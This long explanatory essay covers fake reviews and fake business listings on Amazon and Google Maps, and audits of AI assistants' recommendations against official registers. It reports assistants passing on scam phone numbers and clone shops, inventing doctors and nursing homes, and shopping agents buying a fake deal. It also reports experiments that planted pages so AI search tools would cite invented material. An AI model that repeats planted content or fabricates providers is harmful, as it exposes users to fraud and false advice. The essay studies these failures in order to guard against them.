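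Sherry He and colleagues directly observed purchases of fake reviews. From October 2019 to June 2020, their research assistants monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products for which sellers sought reviews. In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the weekly average rating rose by about 0.11 stars. The rating fell back within two to four weeks, but the increase in sales lasted longer.

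Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising when they bought reviews, so the reviews may not have caused the whole rise in sales. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before it did not get the usual boost, so their products served as a comparison group. Products that kept their bought reviews sold significantly better than that group. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have sold equally well, which is plausible if sellers could not predict the deletions.

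Once sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This is evidence against the idea that fake reviews mostly help good new products get noticed. If the products had been good, their new customers should have kept the ratings up.

The products already had decent ratings when He and colleagues first saw their sellers recruiting fake reviewers. They averaged 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competing products, and only 14% were below four stars. Luca and Zervas, by contrast, found weak reputations among restaurants with filtered reviews. Earlier fake reviews may explain some of the difference, but an assistant shouldn't assume that a business with a good rating has no reason to cheat.

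### Detection and machine-written reviews

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products in He and colleagues' sample. The deleted reviews had several features that a careful reader might take as signs of honesty.

| Average per review | Deleted | Not deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | 98% | 96% |
| Stars | 4.65 | 4.24 |
| Photos | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Text length (not deleted = 100) | 119 | 100 |
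| Title length (not deleted = 100) | 47 | 100 |

Sellers made fake reviews look authentic by having reviewers make a real purchase, encouraging long texts with photos, and usually asking reviewers to wait ten days before posting. They also accepted only reviewers who had already reviewed other products. A "verified purchase" label confirms that someone bought the product, but not whether the seller reimbursed them.

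Amazon seems to target its deletions well, but the average delay was more than 100 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. Products kept most of their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after the campaign ended. If local search works similarly, a business could enter an assistant's candidate set because of reviews that the platform has since removed.

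Google, Yelp and Tripadvisor publish totals of the reviews they block or remove. These totals are hard to interpret because a rise can mean more fraud or better filters, and because they leave out fakes that nobody caught.

Software that looks for fakes in the wording of reviews may miss those written by people who know the business. Mayzlin and colleagues discuss a 2011 experiment in which researchers paid people to write fake hotel reviews and compared them with reviews they took to be truthful. The fakes contained less specific detail about the hotel's layout, but the paid writers had never visited the hotels. An employee writing a fake review could describe the layout accurately. Review length is also an unreliable signal. He and colleagues note that Yelp's filter was less likely to remove longer reviews, whereas the reviews that Amazon deleted were longer than the rest.

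Language models make a review's wording even weaker evidence of whether it is genuine. A business can give a model the layout of the building, the name of the receptionist and a few true complaints, then ask for twenty reviews in different styles. Honest customers use the same tools to tidy their grammar or turn notes into paragraphs. So even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show whether the customer was real.

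ChatGPT suddenly became unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used the interruption to measure how access to such tools affects the number of reviews people write, without having to classify any text. Science Says, which summarises research for marketers, reports that the 2026 journal version covers 4,909 European hotels on Tripadvisor.

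The ban's timing was unrelated to hotels, which makes it a good natural experiment. The comparison still assumes that reviewing in Italy would otherwise have followed its usual pattern, and that the ban stopped people from using such tools. Foreign guests also review Italian hotels, often after they get home, where the ban didn't affect them. A change in the number of reviews also cannot show how many were dishonest, because a guest who uses ChatGPT to write about a real stay counts the same as someone who invents one.

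### Fake-review law

Buying reviews was already illegal in the United States when He and colleagues studied the market. They counted about 23 active groups a day, averaging 568 requests each. That makes about 13,000 requests a day, though sellers who posted in several groups inflate the total. Early enforcement was slight by comparison. In February 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had brought a case against a weight-loss supplement seller that bought Amazon reviews.

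An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 made such cases easier to bring. It bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and it explicitly includes AI-generated reviews. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. The FTC can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break the rule, and in December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies.

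The UK has banned fake reviews since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Sites that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. Before the ban, the CMA relied on slower negotiations. It announced an investigation of online reviews in May 2020 but did not obtain commitments from Google and Amazon to do more against fakes until 2025. In Italy, new rules on hotel and restaurant reviews took effect on 7 April 2026. According to FullTravel's *Online reviews*, they set stricter criteria for valid reviews and give platforms new duties.

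These laws may work better against local businesses than against Amazon sellers. He et al. used trademark records to trace the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those sellers were in China. A plumber has a local address and often a licence that can be revoked, but regulators can easily miss a dozen bought reviews in one town.

### Signals an assistant could use

A burst of new reviews is the most obvious warning sign, since recruiting fake reviewers roughly doubled the number of weekly reviews on Amazon. But a plumber can also get a burst after a hard frost, a mention in the local paper or a decision to start asking every customer for a review. The assistant should compare the plumber with others in the same city, because a frost brings work to all of them. It should also be cautious when the numbers are small, since going from one review a week to two is a doubling.

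A reviewer's history can help identify fake accounts, such as those that praise unrelated businesses in distant cities on the same day. Having few past reviews is weaker evidence that an account is fake, because many people write their first review after an emergency, and the Amazon sellers deliberately chose reviewers who had already written others. An assistant that penalises first-time reviewers would mostly give less weight to honest customers of businesses that people rarely need.

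A difference between a business's ratings on two platforms is informative only after allowing for the platforms' usual difference. The hotels in Mayzlin and colleagues' data averaged 3.95 on Expedia and 3.52 on TripAdvisor, so a hotel with 4.0 and 3.6 is normal, while one with 3.6 and 4.4 deserves a closer look. Even an unusual gap may arise because the two sites attract different guests or because one average rests on only a few reviews. If the rating is unusually low on TripAdvisor, where anyone can post, a competitor may have written the bad reviews, and an assistant that counts every disagreement against the business could penalize it for them.

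Details in a review help an assistant spot fakes when it can check them. A review that praises a plumber's work on gas boilers is suspicious if the firm has no gas licence. Vivid description alone does little to show that a review is genuine, and many satisfied customers write something as short as "came on time, fixed it".

The reviews that follow a burst may be more informative than the burst itself. If a run of five-star reviews is followed by one-star reviews about poor work, the firm's history resembles that of the products whose sellers had stopped buying reviews. But a good firm that took on too many jobs after a favourable article could show the same pattern.

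False alarms matter most where fraud is uncommon. Suppose that 10 of a city's 100 plumbers buy reviews, and that a check flags seven of them along with nine of the 90 honest ones. More than half of the 16 flagged plumbers are honest. An assistant therefore has reason to give the flagged reviews less weight and look for other evidence, but not to tell a user that a particular plumber cheats.

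## Fake business listings and reports of assistants repeating them

Unlike bought reviews, which can promote a real business, a fake listing is a map or directory entry for a business that doesn't exist as described. There may be no workshop at the address, and the person who answers the phone may not represent any identifiable business. An assistant therefore has to check that a business exists, and that the phone number or website reaches it, before it considers how good the business is.

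### How a fake locksmith earns money

Someone locked out at night usually searches for a locksmith nearby, so an operator who wants calls from a whole city has to seem close to everyone in it. Creating thirty listings is less expensive than opening thirty shops, because each listing needs only a name, an address and a phone number.

*Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman et al., 2017) describes how fake locksmith listings usually work. The operator lists a business on the map at a place where no locksmith works and gives it a phone number that looks local. This is typically a cheap, disposable internet (VoIP) number that forwards to a call centre. The call centre quotes a low price and passes the job to somebody in the area, who opens the door and then presses the customer to pay much more. The paper's evidence for the call centres was anecdotal, but Google has since made similar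 allegations in court.

The operator of a fake locksmith listing can make money without employing a locksmith. Google describes scammers who impersonate real businesses to collect customer enquiries, known as leads, and sell them. They get paid whether or not the buyer of the lead is competent. Bad reviews do little to discourage this, because the operator can abandon a listing and create another.

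Fake listings also don't have to last long to make money. Suppose a listing brings in one call a day and the operator sells each call for $20. The abusive listings that Huang and colleagues studied survived for a median of 8.6 days, so a typical one would earn about $170. The operator profits as long as a new listing costs less than that to create.

With restaurants and hotels, scammers hijack a real listing rather than inventing a fake one, because customers go to the building and would notice if it wasn't there. In the most common version, the scammer claims the restaurant's listing online, which prompts Google to mail the restaurant a PIN, then phones and tricks an employee into reading it out. The scammer's replacement listing links to an ordering or booking site that takes a commission. Diners still get the right meal, but the restaurant pays for customers it would have had anyway.

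### What Google's suspended listings showed

Huang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, studied a snapshot of all listings that people had registered through Google's tool for business owners and that appeared on Maps between June 2014 and September 2015. Google had suspended more than 100,000 of them. The researchers treated suspended listings as abusive and active ones as legitimate. They expected few honest businesses among the suspended ones, since owners had at least four months to appeal. They couldn't estimate how many fakes Google had missed, because street photographs may be out of date and the only sure way to check a suspicious locksmith would be to hire one.

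Locksmiths accounted for 25.7% of the abusive listings worldwide, and other contractors, such as plumbers and electricians, for another 14.6%. The United States had 56.5% of the abusive listings, and 43.9% of those were for locksmiths. India came second with 17.5% but had almost no locksmith fraud.

Abusive listings received only 0.5% of impressions on Maps, where an impression is one appearance in a user's results. On an average day, however, 42.7% of US locksmith listings were abusive, and they received 11.1% of locksmith impressions. In West Harrison, New York, 83.3% of locksmith search results were abusive. Food listings received nearly half of all abusive impressions, but many of those customers probably reached the restaurant they wanted.

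Google publicised the study with the claim that fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings. *Spam In, Garbage Out* (2017), a post on a blog about local search, argues that the study doesn't support this and that the true figure could be much higher. The criticism seems right, because the study counts only the fakes that Google caught and measures their share of impressions rather than searches. If every search showed three listings and 0.5% of impressions were abusive, up to 1.5% of searches could include an abusive listing.

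The difference between 42.7% and 11.1% suggests that Google's ranking kept many of the fake locksmiths out of sight. An assistant that picked three US locksmiths at random from the listings of that period would have named at least one abusive listing about 81% of the time, compared with about 30% if it had picked them in proportion to Google's impressions. (Both calculations treat the three picks as independent.) These rates are a decade old, but an assistant that draws its candidates from an unranked directory still gives up whatever protection the ranking provides.

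### Why a postcard was not enough

Google approved new listings by mailing a PIN to the business's address. This confirmed only that someone could collect mail there once, not that a locksmith worked there, and operators of fake listings found several ways to reuse one mailbox. Many rented boxes at UPS stores. Some entered a misspelt New York address that the postal service could read but Google's software could not. Google then asked them where to place the map marker, and they could put it in another state, such as North Carolina.

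Huang and colleagues compared how often abusive and active US listings showed signs of such tricks.

| Feature of the listing | Abusive locksmiths | Active locksmiths | Other abusive contractors | Other active contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified at an address with ten or more listings | 31.2% | 0.8% | 25.8% | 0.5% |
| Verified at a UPS store | 17.0% | 0.4% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Changed postal code after verification | 80.4% | 9.7% | 63.8% | 11.9% |
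| Changed from an unrelated trade | 16.8% | 1.6% | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| Showed a VoIP phone number | 90.6% | 33.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |

The first four features are the most informative, but an assistant will rarely see them because they come from Google's records of verification and edits. It could look up the type of phone number, but how much that helps depends on the trade. On an average day, about 0.7% of listings for contractors other than locksmiths were abusive. Together with the last row of the table, that rate implies that only about 3% of such listings with VoIP (internet phone) numbers were abusive, so an assistant that distrusted every plumber with a VoIP number would mostly penalize honest plumbers. For locksmiths, the same calculation gives about 67%.

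After the study, Google prohibited bulk registration at most addresses and required further verification when a business moved implausibly far, according to UC San Diego's *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*. In October 2026, the trade site Map Observer reported in *Google Testing GBP Government ID Verification Methods* that Google was testing identity checks for business profiles. These checks would make it harder for one operator to pose as fifty businesses, but they wouldn't show whether someone listed as a locksmith is licensed.

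### Lawsuits and removals since then

Google sued an alleged operator of fake business listings in 2023. Google's *We're taking legal action to stop fake review scams* describes more than 350 fraudulent profiles, supported by more than 14,000 fake reviews. The complaint also alleged that the defendants sold leads, according to *Google Maps Fake Listings & Reviews Lawsuit*.

A second lawsuit followed in March 2025. CBS News' *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps* reports that the case began when a Texas business complained that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it. Google then found more than 10,000 illegitimate listings, some invented and some hijacked. Many were for services people need urgently, such as locksmiths and towing, which Google calls "duress verticals". Some customers called a real company's number, but a lead-generation service diverted the call. Google's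 general counsel said the person who arrived often demanded far more than the original quote.

Legitimate locksmiths have complained about both Google and the scammers. Locksmith Ledger's *Is Google Finally Taking Some Action?* (2025) describes the struggle to get fake competitors removed and real locksmiths listed correctly. The problem also extends beyond locksmiths and the United States. Map Observer's *Inside a 900-Listing Google Maps Spam Syndicate* (2026) describes a ring in the Netherlands whose 918 listings, across 18 industries, got past Google's automated detection.

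Google's removal totals for fake business profiles have grown. Google removed 3 million in 2020, according to *Google Maps Spam Efforts Lead To Removal Of 55M Reviews* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2021), and removed or blocked about 12 million in 2023, according to CBS News. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* puts the 2024 total at more than 12 million. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports more than 13 million for 2025, along with 79 million blocked edits to business information. These totals are as hard to interpret as those for removed reviews, and they don't show how many customers called a fake business before Google removed it.

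### Scam phone numbers in AI answers

Scammers can also reach people through a fake number for a real company. In the best-documented case, a traveller searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number and called the one in the AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results. An impostor answered. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* records $768 in fraudulent card charges.

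A Washington Post reporter then found the same number falsely presented as the hotline of other cruise companies in Google and ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*. Google said it had removed the examples the newspaper flagged and was working on "rarer queries like these", as TechSpot reported in *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited appeared to be gone, but that its information could take time to update, so an assistant can keep giving a false number after the source is gone.

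In India, a customer of the delivery service Swiggy Instamart called a supposed support line, and the person who answered asked the customer to share their phone screen and accept a payment request. Swiggy Instamart has no support number because it offers support only by chat, according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*.

Reports have continued through 2026. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) describes search engines and chatbots directing people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes travellers losing thousands of dollars.

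These cases show that assistants repeat scam numbers and illustrate some of the ways it happens. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody reports the calls that reached the right company, and some victims never complain or never learn where the false number came from. Repeating the search later doesn't reveal the frequency either, since the example may have been removed by then.

Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* bases its rate on 178 questions about companies' phone numbers, which the marketing agency put to seven AI search tools. But a wrong number may be out of date or belong to another office, so 36% is not an estimate of how often people reach scammers.

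### Fake shops in AI answers

In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT had linked to clones of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. According to TechSpot's *PSA*, the clones take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details. They offered discounts of up to 80% and used web addresses containing phrases such as "therussellbromleyofficial".

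Anna Jones of Ask Silver pointed out that Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had an official site, although people were still searching for it. That may explain why the clone appeared, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Dunelm does have an official site. Jones also suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the model by putting malicious pages into its data. A simpler possibility is that ChatGPT searched the web and found the clones there.

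Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, ran a larger test. The Verge reported the results in November 2026, and Landymore (2026) summarises them in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it.

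Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language article *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September. The sites Podqi called "risky" included impostor shops, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address may be harmless today, but a scammer could take it over after an assistant has started to recommend it.

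Podqi counted every appearance of a risky site, even in a warning, so although about 9% of all answers contained one, roughly 5% recommended one. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If Podqi collected equal numbers of answers from the three assistants, Gemini and Perplexity together gave a warning in about 3% of theirs.

When asked about regional shops and international delivery, the assistants returned risky sites 16% of the time. They sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, probably because a small brand has fewer genuine pages to compete with a false one.

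Podqi benefits commercially if brands worry about these results, and it decided which sites were risky. It also wrote the questions itself, so the percentages don't describe ordinary shopping. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, so even a sound figure could soon be out of date. Still, Podqi asked a fixed set of questions and counted the good answers along with the bad ones, so its test is better evidence of how often risky sites appear than a collection of complaints would be.

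Getting false material into an assistant's answers can be easy, but it doesn't always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' other topics mostly did not appear. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the marketing agency Fractl got models to recommend a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs.

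An assistant that can make payments may lose the user's money on a bad link before the user sees it. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it, so the mistake is avoidable.

### Checks before giving a name or number

An assistant should start with a source that the business cannot edit. Where locksmiths must be licensed, that source is the licence register. The assistant should check that the licence number, address and any phone number in the register match the listing, as well as the name, because the impostor in the Texas case was using a real firm's identity. Where no licence is required, a locksmith's absence from a register is not evidence that the listing is fake.

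An assistant should take a company's phone number from the company's own website, if it can tell which website is genuine. Anyone can put "official" in a web address, so it is safer to reach the site through a link that a scammer would find hard to plant, such as one from a regulator or a parent company. For a regional shop, the assistant can follow the links on the brand's main site. Scammers can take advantage when companies make their real numbers hard to find. TechSpot reports that Royal Caribbean's number is on its website, in its app and on its invoices, but in the Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the victim says he looked in the app and couldn't find it.

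Agreement between sources is powerful evidence if the sources are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the number in a locksmith's listing is false. Suppose also that another directory would show the same number 90% of the time if it is genuine, but only 5% of the time if it is false. When two more directories agree with the listing, the odds that the number is false become

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.05 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.00034

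or about 1 in 2,900. If both directories copied the listing, however, they would agree with it whether the number was genuine or not. Their agreement adds nothing, and the chance that the number is false is still 10%. Many directories do take their entries from other databases, and scammers can post the same number on dozens of pages themselves. A copy can also outlive the original, so a directory may still show a fake locksmith that Google suspended months ago.

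The assistant therefore has to count how many independent sources the information comes from, rather than how many websites repeat it. Identical descriptions, or the same misspelling in an address, suggest copying. A register entry and an old invoice that show the same number are better evidence than ten directories, because a scammer would have had to falsify two unrelated records.

Searching for the phone number instead of the company also helps. The number in the cruise case appeared under several competing brands, which should have been a warning. A number is suspicious when it appears under names that have no reason to share it. Sharing alone is not enough, since Huang and colleagues found that most widely shared numbers belonged to legitimate chains. This check will miss operators who get a new number for each listing, as many of the fake locksmiths did.

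An honest plumber who has just started out may have no website, no shopfront and an internet phone line, and so fail several of these checks. An assistant that excluded every unverified business would make it harder for good newcomers to find work. It can instead prefer businesses whose identity it has confirmed and tell the user what it could not confirm about the others. For an urgent job, it can also suggest that the user get the firm's full name and the total price before the firm sends anyone.

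Users sometimes assume that a business has a phone number, website or local shop when it does not. Swiggy Instamart had no support line, Russell & Bromley had no official site, and some of Podqi's brands had no regional shop. An assistant that always supplies an answer will be wrong in these cases, and it should instead say that what the user wants does not exist. If the company's own pages offer only chat support, the assistant should say so and link to the chat.

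## Audits that check recommendations against official registers

US public bodies publish registers of doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms, so it is possible to calculate what share of the ones that AI assistants name are real. Nobody can calculate this for US plumbers or locksmiths, because no national list covers them. Ibrahim and Zaki asked AI models to recommend all four kinds of provider that have registers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, from New York, with 19.9 million residents, down to areas of about 600,000, and then looked up every name.

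The audit took place in August 2026. A mid-tier proprietary model, gpt-5.6-terra, answered the same 2,010 prompts twice, once from memory and once with web search on, so the difference between its two sets of answers measures the effect of search. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, answered from memory. It received more phrasings and answered each one three times, which makes comparisons with it less exact.

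A name counted as a match if the register had exactly one provider of that name in the area's main city. Ibrahim and Zaki dropped names that fitted several entries, including big brands such as Morgan Stanley.

### How many of the names were real

Search made a large difference for doctors and nursing homes and a small one for advisory firms and hospitals. These are the match rates for gpt-5.6-terra:

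| Recommended | From memory | With search | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% | +53.1 (47.5 to 58.4) |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% | +38.6 (33.9 to 42.8) |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% | +7.7 (2.9 to 12.2) |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% | +4.2 (1.7 to 6.7) |

On average, the user would be able to find one in nine of the doctors recommended from memory in the register, compared with nearly two in three of those recommended using search.

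The open-weight model did worse still, with matches for only 4% of its doctors and 5 of its 9,081 nursing homes (0.06%). Many of the unmatched homes had names that followed a template, such as the city followed by "Nursing & Rehabilitation Center". Ibrahim and Zaki think that models invent more names where the web says little about individual providers. That fits the pattern, but they did not measure web coverage.

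A name that fails to match a register may still belong to a real business. With search on, nearly half of the recommended hospitals failed to match, and a model reading web pages probably did not make up that many. Different versions of the same name explain part of the gap. For hospitals, Ibrahim and Zaki used a looser rule that lets "UCLA Medical Center" match "Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center", and without it the match rate with search would have been 35.8%. Suburban locations explain some more of the gap, since accepting doctors anywhere in the metropolitan area raised the match rates for doctors to 12.9% from memory and 67.8% with search. The SEC's register also leaves out many small advisers, who register with a state instead.

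The change produced by search is therefore more trustworthy than either match rate alone, because the same matching rules applied to both. However, Ibrahim and Zaki measured it in one proprietary model, which they queried through its API and only in English. A consumer app may search for some questions and not others. Search also raised the cost per answer in this audit from 1 cent to about 8 cents, so companies have a reason to use it sparingly.

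### Names that match by coincidence

A model can produce a name that matches a doctor in the register without having retained anything about that doctor, because a common name like "John Smith" will match somebody in many cities. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this by checking how many of the matched doctors worked in primary care, which every doctor prompt had asked for. Nearly all of them should be primary care doctors if the matches were genuine referrals, but only about 13.5% if they were coincidences, since that is the share of clinicians in the national file who work in primary care.

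The share was 11.4% for the open-weight model, statistically indistinguishable from the national share. So even its 4% match rate overstated its accuracy, and effectively none of its doctor referrals were genuine. For gpt-5.6-terra, the share was 79.9% from memory and 97.9% with search.

Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the matches from gpt-5.6-terra's memory were genuine, but 79.9% suggests a mixture. Suppose that every genuine match was a primary care doctor and that the coincidences had the national mix of specialties. The genuine share g then satisfies

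g + 0.135 × (1 − g) = 0.799

which gives g = 0.77. On those assumptions, about 8% of the doctors that the model named from memory were genuine referrals, rather than 10.8%.

Ibrahim and Zaki also found that it means little for a recommended doctor's name to match a clinician somewhere in the country. Of the open-weight model's doctor names, 80% had a match, but when the researchers shuffled the first and last names at random, 69% of the resulting names did too.

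This weakens one of their other findings. Among the unmatched doctors that gpt-5.6-terra named from memory, 46% shared a name with a clinician in another city. Some may be real doctors whom the model placed in the wrong city, but chance alone could easily produce a figure that high. Either way, a user who searches for the name may find a real doctor and think the recommendation is confirmed.

The open-weight model's match rate for doctors fell from 7.7% in the largest third of metropolitan areas to 3.1% in the smallest third. Ibrahim and Zaki read this as a sign that models retain more about big cities. But if the matches were coincidences, the simpler explanation is that big cities have more doctors, so an invented name is more likely to match one.

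The evidence that area size matters is better for advisory firms. Without search, gpt-5.6-terra's match rate for firms was 53.4% in the largest areas and 36.6% in the smallest. Its rates for doctors and hospitals also fell, but those declines were uncertain once Ibrahim and Zaki allowed for repeated questions about the same places. With search, area size made little difference in any of the four domains, so search probably helps people in smaller cities most.

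### Refusals depend on the wording

A model that cannot name a real doctor could decline to name any. The open-weight model refused 40% of requests for nursing homes, 31% for doctors, 31% for advisory firms, 14% for hospitals and none for restaurants. Within each domain, almost all of the variation in refusals came from the phrasing. The model never refused a prompt to "list a few well-regarded options", but it refused most requests that asked which doctor or nursing home it would pick for a family member or trust most.

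The model's doctor referrals were worthless however the request was phrased, yet it was more likely to refuse a request for personal advice than a request for a plain list. Refusing was the better answer, since people who asked for a list got invented names.

In a pilot test, adding "individual doctors only, not practices" to the instructions raised refusals from 22 of 108 responses to between 61 and 68. Asking for a numbered list with each doctor's full name and clinic did not have this effect, so the main audit used that instruction. Without that instruction, models often named a practice or a health system instead of a person. The match rates for doctors therefore apply to users who want an individual's name, and someone who would accept a clinic might get better results.

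The proprietary model rarely refused. It named at least one provider in 90% or more of its answers about hospitals, nursing homes and firms, with or without search. For doctors, the figure was 67% from memory and 93% with search.

### Whether the real providers were good

Ibrahim and Zaki also checked the quality of the matched providers, using Medicare's one-to-five star ratings for nursing homes and hospitals and the SEC's misconduct disclosures for advisory firms.

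| Measure | Register average | Open-weight, memory | gpt-5.6-terra, memory | gpt-5.6-terra, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes, mean stars | 2.88 | too few matches | 3.40 | 4.44 |
| Hospitals, mean stars | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| Advisory firms with a disclosure | 5.1% | 39.4% | 18.3% | 1.7% |

The nursing-home result is impressive but partly circular. With search on, 88% of the answers cited at least one government source, usually Care Compare, the Medicare site that publishes the star ratings the audit used to grade the answers. So the 4.44 shows that the model can find a public quality proxy and choose by it, which is useful. It is weaker evidence that residents of the recommended homes get better care, because the ratings are contested and homes supply some of the underlying data.

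Hospital recommendations were close to average in all three conditions. One reason may be that a city has far fewer hospitals than nursing homes. If a city has five hospitals and the model names three, their average can't be far from the city's.

Medicare publishes quality scores for only some clinicians. The recommended doctors' average scores ranged from 84.2 to 86.9, compared with 84.1 for the register, but doctors with scores may differ from those without.

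### Misconduct records and visibility

The results for advisory firms are the most worrying for memory-only answers. Ibrahim and Zaki propose that visibility explains them. A model most easily recalls the firms that people have written most about, and enforcement actions generate news coverage, so an action that should count against a firm would make the model more likely to name it. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

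Firm size could also explain the higher disclosure rate, because the models favoured large firms, and a firm with thousands of employees has more people who could get into trouble than a firm with five. Among registered firms with more than 100 employees, 22.6% have a disclosure. Among firms of that size that gpt-5.6-terra named from memory, the rate was 31.5%, or 1.4 times as high. Ibrahim and Zaki's abstract gives the excess as 3.6 times the register's rate "even after adjusting for firm size", but 3.6 is the ratio before the adjustment.

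Even the 1.4 may be partly due to size, because the "more than 100 employees" category includes both firms with 150 employees and firms with 15,000. It also depends on a few firms that the model named repeatedly. When Ibrahim and Zaki counted each large firm once, the rate was 29.2%, which was not significantly above 22.6%. Repeated recommendations matter to users, who are more likely to encounter a firm that the model names often, but they are weak evidence that the model generally favours firms with bad records.

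The open-weight model's excess is harder to explain away, because its rate is 39.4%, compared with 14.8% for a set of registered firms with the same mix of sizes. The rate fell to 25.0% when Ibrahim and Zaki kept only the three phrasings that the model never refused, so how large the excess is depends heavily on how people ask.

With search, large firms fell from 55% to 13% of gpt-5.6-terra's matches, and the large firms that remained had a lower disclosure rate (8.8%). As roughly estimated from the published rates, the overall disclosure rate would have fallen from 18.3% to about 6% if only the mix of firm sizes had changed, and to about 5% if only the rates within each size group had changed. With both changes, it fell to 1.7%.

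A firm with few employees can have a clean record mainly because it has had few chances to get a bad one, so the audit doesn't show that the small firms are ten times safer. The SEC's form also puts events of very different severity under one heading, and the audit counted them all equally.

### Which sources the answers cited

Ibrahim and Zaki compared the sources cited in the search-backed answers. Government pages made up 35.8% of the citations for nursing homes, 20.7% for advisory firms, 10.4% for hospitals and 0.3% for doctors. The answers about doctors relied instead on health systems' marketing and on appointment-booking sites.

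These results suggest that search improves the quality of recommendations when it finds an official register, and otherwise finds providers who are real but ordinary. That is plausible, but the evidence covers only four domains with different quality measures, and the assistant may not have based its choice on the page it cited. Some of the nursing-home citations also led to commercial sites that republish Medicare's data and can add advertising or change the order of the homes.

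Another model might cite a different mix of sources. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions. The share leading to businesses selling treatments was 53% for Meta's Llama, 24% for ChatGPT, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The researchers asked about treatments rather than for a doctor, but differences that large make it risky to generalise from gpt-5.6-terra to other assistants.

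The researchers also found that 17.3% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that nobody had asked about. They believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells to appear in related searches. A doctor's office could appear in an assistant's searches the same way, by publishing pages about conditions it doesn't treat.

The 0.3% for doctors is a missed opportunity, because an assistant could catch many invented doctors and wrong specialties by looking up each name in Medicare's clinician file before answering. The file wouldn't show which doctors are best.

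### Restaurants with many reviews

Restaurants have no national quality register, so Ibrahim and Zaki used star ratings and review counts from Google Maps to separate quality from visibility. They compared the recommended restaurants in 13 metropolitan areas with 216 drawn at random from city inspection lists. The typical restaurant on those lists had 4.42 stars and 357 reviews.

| Restaurants | Median review count, compared with typical | Mean rating, compared with typical |
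|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, memory | 5.3 times | +0.07 stars |
| gpt-5.6-terra, memory | 3.6 times | +0.10 stars |
| gpt-5.6-terra, search | 2.9 times | +0.11 stars |
| Google Maps' own results | 4.8 times | +0.17 stars |

Because most ratings are close together, Ibrahim and Zaki also measured both differences in standard deviations. The recommended restaurants were 0.93 to 1.21 standard deviations above typical in review count, but only 0.22 to 0.35 above typical in rating.

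Caution about small samples can't explain why the models chose restaurants with three to five times the typical number of reviews. An assistant might have a good reason to prefer long records, since an average based on few reviews is unreliable, but 357 reviews are already plenty. With the market mean at 4.42 and m at 30, as in the plumber example, a restaurant with 4.8 stars and 357 reviews has a shrunken rating of 4.77. A thousand more reviews would raise it by only 0.02.

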